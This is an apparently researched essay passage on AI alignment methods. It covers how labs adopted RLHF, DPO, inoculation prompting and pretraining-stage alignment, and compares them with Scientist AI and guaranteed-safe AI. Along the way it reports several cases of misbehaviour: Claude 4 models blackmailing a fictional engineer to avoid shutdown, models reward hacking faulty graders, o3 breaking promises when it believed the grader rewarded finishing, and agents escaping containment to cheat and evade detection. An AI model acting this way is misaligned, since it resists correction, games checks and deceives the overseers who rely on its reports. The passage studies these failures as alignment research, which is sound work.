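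Settling on a standard is also risky when experts have not agreed on one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds no stable scientific consensus in the field and notes that emerging safety practices often conflict with established risk management in other industries. Some of today's practices may therefore be common only because a few companies adopted them first.

Defenders of the code can reply that it specifies results more than methods. The signatories accept that it should encourage companies to advance the state of the art, and the provision for alternative means would let a company use a better method. Rules can even create a market for such a method. If a regulator demanded strong evidence that an AI agent could never exceed a payment limit, a company with a mathematical proof would have an advantage over one with only test results. Nothing in the code protects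 old equipment the way regulation once protected Britain's small coal wagons.

Official research priorities also extend beyond training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published by the Singapore AI Safety Institute, has separate sections on specifying what a system should do, building it and verifying that it works as specified. The document does not provide funding, but researchers in formal verification can cite it when they apply for grants.

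The defenders are right about the wording, so for now these rules do little to lock in training-based alignment. They are more likely to entrench ways of assessing risk, such as tests of dangerous abilities and thresholds for action, because the documents describe these in most detail. That could still disadvantage a new method whose main benefit the usual tests don't measure.

Outcome rules work best for failures that are frequent enough to count. A regulator can measure how often an assistant makes unauthorised payments, but cannot wait to see which alignment method leads to fewer catastrophes. For rare disasters, it has to judge a company's reasons for expecting safety, which the company can present as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Arb Research lists published sketches of safety cases based on debate between AI systems and on outside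 control, so the format does not depend on one alignment method. But a regulator whose staff have only assessed models trained on feedback may find an argument about a different kind of system much harder to check.

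## How often laboratories have changed their alignment methods

AI companies have changed their alignment methods often, even though most researchers work on familiar techniques. Between 2022 and 2026, the companies used at least seven new methods in released models. Most of these changed only one part of the training process.

### Changes from 2017 to 2026

RLHF took the longest to reach a product. In June 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues used people's choices between pairs of short clips to train systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*). People judged less than 1% of what the systems did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach some new behaviours. Other researchers applied the technique to summarising text in 2019 and 2020.

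OpenAI then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on GPT-3, a general language model. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's outputs. The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. Customers had already tried earlier InstructGPT models trained only on example answers, so RLHF added a stage to the existing training.

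Later methods reached released models much faster:

| Method | Published | In a released model | What it replaced | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | June 2017 | InstructGPT, early 2022 | Reliance on prompts and example answers alone | The pretrained model, example answers |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | Claude, by May 2023 | Many of the human comparisons | Reward model, reinforcement learning |
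| DPO | May 2023 | Open models, late 2023 | Reward model, reinforcement learning | Comparisons between replies |
| GRPO, often with automatic checks | February 2024 | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | PPO's additional network, often the reward model | Reinforcement learning |
| Deliberative alignment | December 2024 | OpenAI's o1, the same month | Leaving the model to infer safety rules from examples | Example answers, reinforcement learning |
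| Inoculation prompting | October 2025 | Claude, by November 2025 | Nothing | The whole process |
| Anthropic's explanatory constitution | January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | A list of separate principles | Training on written principles |

Deliberative alignment is OpenAI's method of training a model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) describes it as common at the leading laboratories, along with Constitutional AI and reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Companies often combine these methods or keep using older ones. For example, the open model Olmo 3 still used DPO in 2025.

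In inoculation prompting, developers ask a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterwards. For example, a programming task may have a faulty grader that accepts any program written to fool its tests. A model that discovers this gets a high reward and may learn that cheating is acceptable in general. If developers state in the training prompt that fooling the tests is fine for this task, the model is only following instructions. They remove that sentence after training, and the model then cheats less than it otherwise would. Arb Research explains that the aim is to stop mild misbehaviour from making a model more inclined to every other kind. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it was already using the technique to train Claude. Adopting it required little more than editing prompts.

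Anthropic also changed its constitution before announcing the change. Caputo dates the first published version to 9 May 2023. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that in late 2025 a user got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values, and an Anthropic employee confirmed that the company had used it in training. The version that Anthropic published in January 2026 is over 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long and explains the reasons behind its principles.

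Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested whether explaining rules helps by giving open models the same five rules in three forms. Given only the rules, one model reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify harmful actions 20% of the time. That rate fell to 12% with more detailed rules and to 2% with explanations of the values behind the rules.

The delay between publication and use has shrunk from almost five years to nothing, but this overstates how much faster companies now adopt new ideas. In 2017 there was no general language model worth aligning, and by 2024 companies were publishing methods already in their products. The table also leaves out methods that companies never adopted, so it cannot show how many good ideas they passed over.

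### Alignment before fine-tuning

Most of these methods are applied after pretraining. Starting alignment during pretraining is the hardest change a company can make while still relying on training, because pretraining uses most of the computing power and is too expensive to repeat for every new idea.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried building human preferences into pretraining. They used small models with 124 million weights, trained on 3.3 billion tokens of text. They wanted to prevent offensive language, leaks of personal data and badly formatted Python code. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of code in the training data.

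The best of the researchers' five techniques, conditional training, put a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of each sentence. The model learned from both kinds of sentence and learned to tell them apart. The researchers then started its outputs with the "good" marker. Its average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. The model did about as well as an ordinary model on language tests, though worse on programming.

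Starting feedback later in training was less effective. For personal data, the score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with feedback throughout training, 0.0018 with feedback in the second half only and 0.0023 with feedback in the last tenth. The model that had feedback throughout was also harder to attack. It leaked as much personal data after ten rounds of hostile prompts as a fine-tuned model did after one.

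Korbak and colleagues compared pretraining with feedback to supervised fine-tuning, because their own attempts at reinforcement learning had worked less well, so the experiment did not show that pretraining with feedback beats RLHF at its best. A program can also spot an insult or a phone number much more easily than bad advice about someone's savings.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that models trained only on the safest data were easier to attack than models trained on everything, probably because their training data contained no unsafe material. Adding lessons in ethics and rewritten versions of unsafe text made the models safer.

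Tice and colleagues studied a different influence, the text about AI in a model's training data. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens and then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. One model got ordinary data, and another got data with most discussion of AI removed. For two more, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other.

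The researchers then gave the models 4,174 dilemmas, each with one aligned and one misaligned choice. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. About two thirds of the dilemmas involved situations like those in the invented documents, and the rest tested whether the effect carried over to new situations.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, situations like those in the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
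|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All the models then went through the same fine-tuning and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI still chose the misaligned option only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Its average score on seven capability tests was about 4 percentage points lower. These were small models answering two-choice questions, and Tice and colleagues did not test whether the benefit would last through reinforcement learning.

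Anthropic was already doing something similar. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's response to a failure in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, which did not prepare them to act as agents with tools.

Anthropic first tried training a model on thousands of similar dilemmas, but this only cut the rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%. It got better results when, before any fine-tuning, it trained the model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI systems. In one experiment this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic has used techniques from this work on every Claude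 model released since Opus 4.5.

### Why earlier training caught on slowly

Korbak and colleagues published their paper almost three years before Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Google moved much faster, putting similar markers into a fraction of the pretraining data for PaLM 2, which it released in May 2023. Korbak and colleagues cite good results for toxicity. The method was therefore adopted quickly for one narrow purpose but apparently slowly as a general approach to alignment. Companies reveal little about their pretraining data, so some may have done more than outsiders know.

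Cost explains part of the delay. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on an advanced AI chip. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is $40,000 for a model far smaller than any leading company's. A developer who wanted to revise a principle would have to pay that again. Some techniques also slow training. The method in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) takes longer than ordinary pretraining because a finished model evaluates and rewrites text while another model trains on it.

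Tice and colleagues found that a version requiring much less compute worked nearly as well. They took a model that had finished normal pretraining and trained it on another 1 billion tokens, half of them from the documents about well-behaved AI. If compute rises in proportion to tokens, this takes about 36 chip-hours. After fine-tuning, the model made the misaligned choice 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout. Anthropic also adds its documents late. Since the version that caught on requires less compute, the amount of compute needed was probably a large part of why the idea had not caught on earlier.

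Researchers also had reason to doubt that early training would work. Li and colleagues trained open models on documents about the models' rules between pretraining and fine-tuning, a stage called midtraining. On one model, midtraining and fine-tuning together cut the rate of serious misconduct from 68% to 5%, while a method based on OpenAI's deliberative alignment cut it only to 48%. On a second model the gap was smaller, and it disappeared with enough fine-tuning data. A company with plenty of that data might gain little from midtraining.

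Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found a more serious weakness. They trained a model to choose ships for trade routes, first giving it 190 million tokens of documents about a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and pursuing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%, though in conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

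This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that the benefits of its documents last, because Anthropic's later training pushed in the same direction as the documents. It suggests that early training can strengthen good fine-tuning but will not make up for fine-tuning that rewards the wrong thing. Baines and colleagues think the public evidence is too weak to say that midtraining solves the central difficulties of alignment, although companies may have better unpublished versions. Other researchers are still developing the idea. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), for instance, inserts short reflections on safety at regular points in the pretraining text.

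The evidence for entrenchment is weaker. Training on extra documents lets a company keep its reward models, algorithms and environments, so switching is easy. Habit could still have mattered. Tice and colleagues point out that the usual focus on post-training assumes that pretraining produces a fairly neutral model, and people who believe this have no reason to look for improvements in pretraining. But Anthropic knew of the idea in 2023, since two of Korbak's co-authors worked there. One of them, Samuel Bowman, also contributed to *Teaching Claude Why*. The company acted after its existing training had visibly failed, and cost and doubts about the idea could explain that timing at least as well as entrenchment.

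### Hacking data and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, amid growing fears of AI-powered cyberattacks, the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large model with reduced hacking abilities (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). Moonshot had removed cybersecurity material from both the training text and the reinforcement learning environments.

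InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that Moonshot's new model scored 81% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. Moonshot therefore gave up some of the model's hacking ability, though it still outperformed its predecessor.

Moonshot publishes its models' weights, so anyone can run them without outside filters or train them to stop refusing. Refusals were also unreliable. TechInformed reports that the earlier Kimi K3 attempted cyberattacks in official tests despite its safeguards. A model that never learned a skill is safer in this respect, whatever the user does to it.

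Moonshot removed the data to prevent people from misusing the model, which is separate from making a model pursue its developers' aims. Moonshot may not have changed the original pretraining either. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. Still, the case shows that a company competing for customers will remove useful data for safety, even if this makes its model somewhat less capable.

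### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Companies have also cut back on safety research they had invested heavily in. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large public collection of sparse autoencoders, but its interpretability team deprioritized these tools the next year after poor results. Arb Research's list of the company's later work includes *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, so the team changed direction but stayed in the field.

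Past spending on sparse autoencoders evidently did not keep this team from changing direction. But sparse autoencoders are a way of studying models, and no product relied on them for its safety, so the team could turn to other work without retraining a model or persuading anyone else to switch. Replacing RLHF in a product with a billion users would be a much larger decision.

### How well Arthur's model fits AI companies

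In Arthur's model, many small adopters each choose a technology once, whereas the handful of companies that train the leading AI models each do so repeatedly.

A larger company can more easily invest in a method that starts badly. In Arthur's second example, B starts with a lower payoff than A but improves faster. A company planning 100 training runs would choose B, but one planning only 50 would choose A, because its total payoff would be 622.5 from A and 567.5 from B. If four companies with 50 runs each shared their experience, together they could get 6,770 from B and only 3,990 from A. A few large adopters are therefore less likely to become locked in than many small ones, but each may still be too small to develop B alone.

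A new method is also harder to justify once another is established. If companies have already used A 100 times and everyone can learn from that experience, B is worthwhile only for a company that plans more than 161 runs of its own. The number of runs a real company can count on depends on whether it learns as much from small experiments as from full-scale training.

Companies train new models often, which gives them many chances to reconsider their alignment methods. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and had followed it with K3 and K3.1 Pro by October 2026. A new model need not use the same training method as older ones, whereas a new railway gauge had to work with the lines already in use. Companies have more chances to change post-training than pretraining, though, because they can build a new model on an existing base, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro.

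Unlike the adopters in Arthur's model, companies can also try a method before committing to it. Anthropic tested its documents and stories on experimental copies of Claude models. It found that the documents and stories added to the benefits of better example answers and more varied reinforcement learning, so it did not have to choose between them. In Arthur's model each adopter picks A or B, which fits a choice between training and some wholly different design better than it fits these additions.

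Arthur assumed that nobody owns the competing technologies. AI companies do not usually own a general alignment method either, but they can profit from a better one through the models they sell. OpenAI had good reason to pay to develop RLHF once it knew that customers would like the results. Unlike pesticide manufacturers, AI companies do not sell the existing method, so a better one would not threaten their sales. The incentive is weaker for a method whose only advantage is preventing rare disasters, because customers may never notice the difference.

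The assumption of imperfect foresight fits best. Anthropic's chat-based safety training was adequate while people mainly talked to Claude, but the company did not foresee how badly it would carry over to agents. Anthropic discovered the problem in a test and had changed its training by the end of 2025. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their new techniques may also become less effective as models grow more capable. If a failure appeared only in a much more powerful system, there might be too little time to develop another method.

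### Which parts have changed

Companies have readily switched algorithms. They have also changed who or what judges a model's replies, from contractors to automatic checks and AI systems given written principles. Since late 2025, at least one leading company has begun some of its alignment work before fine-tuning.

The general sequence of training stages has changed much less. In 2022, InstructGPT learned from example answers and then through reinforcement learning. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a longer post-training process that still includes a large reinforcement learning stage. Research notes on its successor, *Kimi K3*, list fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning for nine specialised versions, and distillation of those versions into a single model. Anthropic trains on documents first, but Kutasov and colleagues say this does not replace good reinforcement learning.

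After each of these changes, training was still the company's main way of aligning its models. Entrenchment could explain this, but so could the lack of a better approach.

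## Whether any approach outside current training is better

Locking in training-based alignment does real harm only if a better method exists or people could develop one. The case for looking elsewhere rests partly on evidence that reinforcement learning can teach models to produce whatever their evaluator scores highly. Proposals for Scientist AI, guaranteed-safe AI and brain-like AI would change the approach considerably, but they are all far less developed than RLHF, so the case for them still rests mostly on argument.

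### Models that side with their grader

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for behavior its grader approves of, which developers hope is the behavior they intend. As long as the grader and the developers agree, a model that pursues the developers' aims behaves exactly like one that pursues a high score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished these two kinds of model by changing what a model believes about its grader.

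Researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Neither set shows an AI acting on the preferences, so the models have no examples to imitate. The researchers used documents instead of stating the preferences in a prompt because a model might recognise a prompt as a test and choose whatever it thought the testers wanted.

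They tried this on a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, using versions saved before any safety training. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needs to complete a programming task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
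| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less over training, so later versions had not just become more obedient to everyone in the documents.

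As a check, the researchers measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests. This training should make a model more sensitive to its grader, and it did. On one style choice, the average difference rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Another check was less successful because a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks, which Højmark and colleagues attribute to weak training. The method is probably better at detecting a change than at showing whether a model favours the grader or the user overall.

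These results could mean that more training will not solve the problem. A model that correctly guesses what the grader wants gets full marks, so the reward does not discourage guessing. If developers punish a dishonest answer, the model may learn only that this grader checks for honesty. This is a hypothesis from Højmark and colleagues, whose evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. OpenAI also gave the released o3 safety training that the versions they studied lacked.

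### The problem with a fixed description of values

*The Specification Trap* argues that better data would not be enough, because any fixed description of human values faces three problems:

- Records of what people choose do not settle what they ought to choose. An annotator who prefers a reply may be acting on a deep conviction, a passing whim or a misunderstanding.
- Values such as liberty and equality conflict, and there may be no common scale for weighing them. A reward model has to turn them into one number anyway.
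- AI changes the world that the description was written for. A developer might train an assistant to act only with the user's consent. If people grow attached to the assistant and approve things they would otherwise refuse, "consent" no longer protects them as it did.

According to this argument, a solution to one problem runs into another. Developers could keep a separate score for each value, but the system must still weigh the values against each other to choose a single action. They could keep collecting new judgments, but people may express these in terms that AI has already made out of date. Regular retraining only replaces one fixed snapshot of people's judgments with a newer one, which the paper calls "a fresher dead snapshot".

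The argument is more persuasive about human values in general than about alignment in the narrower sense of doing what developers intend. A company doesn't need to work out how to weigh liberty against equality before it limits an assistant's spending to £500 a day. *The Specification Trap* accepts that fixed descriptions are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor. Its main concern is a highly capable, independent system that finds gaps in the description faster than developers can close them.

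The paper's alternative is a system whose values keep developing through interaction with others. Later papers in the same research programme are supposed to specify and test such a system. Until they do, the argument is only a reason to look for another method.

### Evidence that training is improving

Recent models give some reason to think that developers can fix these weaknesses while still relying on training. Højmark and colleagues report that in June 2026 the evaluator METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. The two tests were different, so the results don't show exactly how much OpenAI's models improved, but they suggest that a company can go from one of the worst records to one of the best within months. Anthropic's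 success in reducing blackmail by its models also suggests that developers can fix such problems.

But a model that pursues approval would also do well on a test it recognised. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity that found signs the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Behaviour outside tests has also been worrying. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes incidents in 2026 in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection.

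Repeating the o3 experiment before and after safety training would help settle whether any approach outside current training is better. If ordinary safety training cut the 78-point difference to almost nothing, and the difference stayed small on unfamiliar tasks, the case for a new approach would be much weaker.

### Scientist AI

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how Scientist AI would make predictions without pursuing goals:

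1. Software rewrites the training data to separate claims from facts. An old advertisement saying that smoking is harmless becomes "this advertisement claimed that smoking is harmless". Measurements and mathematical proofs can count as facts.
2. A neural network called the Predictor learns to estimate how likely statements are to be true. To explain the advertisement, it has to consider whether smoking really is harmless, and perhaps who paid for the advertisement. A second component suggests such explanations, and the Predictor judges how probable they are.
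3. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data. Developers never reward it for what people do after reading its answers, so training does not favour answers that influence people.
4. Separate code, the guardrail, asks the Predictor how much an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm. If the increase is too large, the guardrail withholds the answer.

The target of the second step is the Bayesian posterior, meaning the starting probabilities revised in the light of the data:

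P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here P_0 is the starting probabilities, D_n is the data, y is the statement being assessed, and x is the context. If the Predictor came close to this target, its stated probabilities would reflect how uncertain the evidence is, rather than what a user hopes to hear.

The guardrail compares log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the harm happens to the chance that it does not. Suppose the chance of harm is 1% if the system stays silent and 3% if it answers. The log-odds rise by about 1.1, so a guardrail with a limit of 1 would block the answer.

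Bengio and colleagues then set a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised Predictors were sorted into groups, each containing Predictors of about equal accuracy, R would be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that a trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million. In practice, nobody can calculate either number directly, so the conclusion depends on arguments that both are small.

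The argument about R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. For the chatbot to harm 100 users gradually, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each user, or 10,000 in all. If the errors were independent and each had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 happening would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They say this calculation only illustrates the scale and their theorem does not assume independence.

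But the chance of a Predictor making all 10,000 errors depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. If a single misunderstanding of manipulation caused them all, and 1% of Predictors had it, the chance would be 1%. Neural networks do repeat the same mistake in similar situations. Bengio and colleagues reply that nothing in the training would push a Predictor towards a harmful pattern, so one could arise only by accident. They propose training many Predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones. This search could refute their claim if it found many, but it could not prove the claim.

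Another objection is that a very capable system might develop goals even if nobody trained it to act. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* raises this possibility and adds that even a system without goals could manipulate people or help someone misuse it. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor can forecast how its answers would affect people without being selected for those effects. They also accept that the network might hold beliefs it cannot express in words, a problem they have only partly solved.

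The safety argument covers the Predictor's own hidden goals but not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of any agent someone builds around it. This is a serious gap for a company that wants to sell agents.

LawZero, Bengio's organisation, answers the worry about cost by saying that safety and accuracy support each other. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that the honesty that makes the system useful also makes deception unlikely. Even if this is right, an honest predictor could still cost much more to train than an equally capable language model.

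The Scientist AI design is still at an early stage. The 2026 paper describes what the software that separates claims from facts must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm for it. The experiments that LawZero describes on its research page tested whether existing language models with 8 to 32 billion weights could detect interference with their internal activity. They did not test the Scientist AI design.

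According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. LawZero (2026) also announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA to train and evaluate the system's main components. LawZero's first product is supposed to be a guardrail for other companies' agents, which customers could use while keeping their existing models.

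### Guaranteed-safe AI

Guaranteed-safe AI would rely on mathematical evidence about what a system can do. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues described it as combining a world model, a specification and a verifier. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop it, and also supported Bengio and colleagues' work on Scientist AI.

For an AI controller that runs an insulin pump, the world model would describe how insulin, food and exercise affect the patient's blood sugar, and how uncertain each effect is. The specification might require the chance of dangerously low blood sugar on any day to stay below one in 100,000. The verifier would search for a proof that the controller meets this limit in every situation the world model allows. If it couldn't find one, the controller would not be used.

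This goes further than the program that blocks forbidden payments. That program can check a payment limit without predicting anything, because the limit concerns only the payment, whereas the safety of an insulin dose depends on what happens afterwards.

The proof is only as good as the world model and the specification. If the model leaves out a medicine that the patient later takes, the proof may not apply. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* notes that a guarantee can also fail to bring safety if the formal definition is too narrow to exclude every catastrophe, or if the safe system performs so poorly that nobody uses it. The criticism in *The Specification Trap* also applies, since a formal specification is a fixed description of what people want.

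Supporters can reply that the world model may include a wide range of possible effects, and that a monitor can switch to a simple backup if readings stop matching the model. This is a good answer for an insulin pump, which gets frequent readings of the blood sugar it has to control. It is less convincing for a general assistant that advises millions of people about their careers and families, because nobody has a mathematical model of everything the assistant could affect. Proofs are therefore more likely to succeed first in narrow uses with measurable dangers.

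### Brain-like approaches

People often care about one another even when nobody is checking. Researchers in brain-like AI safety, a field Steven Byrnes has done much to develop, try to find out how this happens and use the same mechanism in AI.

A child who makes a friend cry may feel bad without any punishment. In Byrnes's account, older parts of the brain react to what the learning parts are thinking about, and these reactions work as rewards. Researchers would identify the reactions behind compassion, describe them precisely enough to program, and train an AI system with rewards of that kind. RLHF rewards a system when its output pleases a judge, whereas a brain-like system could get a reward or penalty for what it was thinking, even if no judge saw the result.

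Neuroscientists do not understand these reactions well enough to program them. Human instincts also produce cruelty and prejudice, and a system without a body or a childhood might develop differently even with the right rewards. The method is meant for AI that learns much as a brain does, so it may not work for language models. Supporters reply that people are the best evidence that a learning system can come to care about others without being given a complete list of values. The work so far is mainly theoretical, so it has no results to compare with those of trained language models.

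A brain-like system and the Predictor in Scientist AI would both still learn by training. Adopting either would replace the reward-and-feedback pipeline, but developers would still shape behaviour through training. Guaranteed-safe AI would depart further from current methods, because its safety would come from a proof.

### Why shared failures matter

A new method could be worth having even if it were less reliable than RLHF, as long as it failed in different circumstances. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* takes seven methods and seven conditions that could defeat them, and judges each combination from published research and argument. "Yes" in this table means that the condition could plausibly make the method fail:

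| Method | High cost | Leaps in capability | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Judging as hard as doing | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
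| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear | No | No | Yes |

In weak-to-strong training, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. Representation engineering finds patterns of internal activity linked to ideas such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger system on the combined result. (The paper's summary and its discussion disagree about whether deception and collusion threaten amplification, so the table calls these unclear.)

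RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five weaknesses. If a model learned early to deceive its trainers, for example, all three might fail together. Combining them would therefore add less protection than it seems to.

The paper illustrates this with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together.

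A weaker method can be valuable for the same reason. Suppose RLHF and AI feedback each fail 5% of the time, in exactly the same cases. Using both still leaves a 5% risk. Adding a different safeguard to RLHF that fails 20% of the time, independently of RLHF, would cut the risk to 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%. RLHF would be the best single choice, but a field that worked only on RLHF and similar methods would miss most of the available reduction in risk.

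The table doesn't give the probabilities needed for such a calculation. A "yes" may mean a remote danger or a likely one, so Scientist AI's short list of weaknesses does not show that it is safer than RLHF. The analysis also leaves out guaranteed-safe and brain-like AI.

It does suggest that people could get some variety in alignment methods without giving up language models. Debate and representation engineering share only one definite weakness in the table, dangerous generalisation. Both might fit into how companies train models now, although nobody yet knows whether they would work well together.

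### What a fair comparison would measure

Comparing Scientist AI with RLHF today would mostly measure how much people have invested in each. But it would also be unjustified to assume that Scientist AI would catch up with equal funding, since many ideas stay bad however much people spend on them.

Researchers could compare the methods by giving each the same total budget, including pretraining. Giving each the same pretrained model would be unfair to Scientist AI, which needs different data and training from the start. Repeating the comparison at several sizes would show how quickly each method improves as size increases.

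Here is an invented result, with the share of test cases in which each system causes harm:

| Budget | Established method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 20% |
| 10 | 6% | 10% |
| 100 | 4.5% | 5% |

The established method is better at every budget tested, but the new method improves faster as the budget grows. Each tenfold increase cuts the established method's harm rate by a quarter and the new method's by half. If both trends continued, the rates at a budget of 1,000 would be about 3.4% for the established method and 2.5% for the new one. The trends might not continue, so the results would justify a larger trial but not an immediate switch.

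The researchers should also compare how useful the systems are, because one that refuses every request would cause little harm but also be of little use. Some tests should vary what the system has reason to believe about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did. A method that works only when the system expects to be checked would be a poor choice for work that nobody can check.

Researchers comparing methods should also record which cases each one gets wrong. If two methods each fail on 50 of 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, they will share about two or three. If they share 40, the second method adds little protection, even if it is based on a completely different theory.

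A guardrail would be easier to compare than a complete AI system. If LawZero has a working guardrail in 2027, testers could give it and an ordinary language model the same records of agents' proposed actions and have each estimate the chance of harm. They could then count the harmful actions each would have allowed and the harmless ones it would have blocked, and check whether actions given a 10% chance of harm caused harm about one time in ten.

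## AI systems that do alignment research

Comparing alignment methods fairly would take a lot of skilled work. AI agents can now do some of it for a small fraction of a researcher's pay, which makes unfamiliar methods cheaper to build and test. But agents need a score to work towards, and the methods that are easiest to score are mostly the established ones, so automation could also increase their advantage.

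Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, estimate that an automated researcher costs about $4 an hour to run, while they paid human researchers $150. Suppose that adjusting an existing training method takes 100 hours of work and $1,000 of computing, and that a method with its own pretraining takes 1,000 hours and $100,000. If agents needed as many hours as people, the totals would be:

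| Project | With human researchers | With AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting an existing method | $16,000 | $1,400 |
| Developing a method with its own pretraining | $250,000 | $104,000 |

The unfamiliar method now costs less than half as much as it did, so a funder who could not afford it before might try it. But its cost relative to an adjustment has risen from about 16 times to about 74 times, because cheaper labour does not reduce the cost of computing. A laboratory that wants many results for its money therefore has more reason than before to make adjustments.

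### What automated researchers worked on in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues on weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. They scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's performance and what the strong model would achieve if trained on correct answers. If the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong one would get 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 75% scores 0.75.

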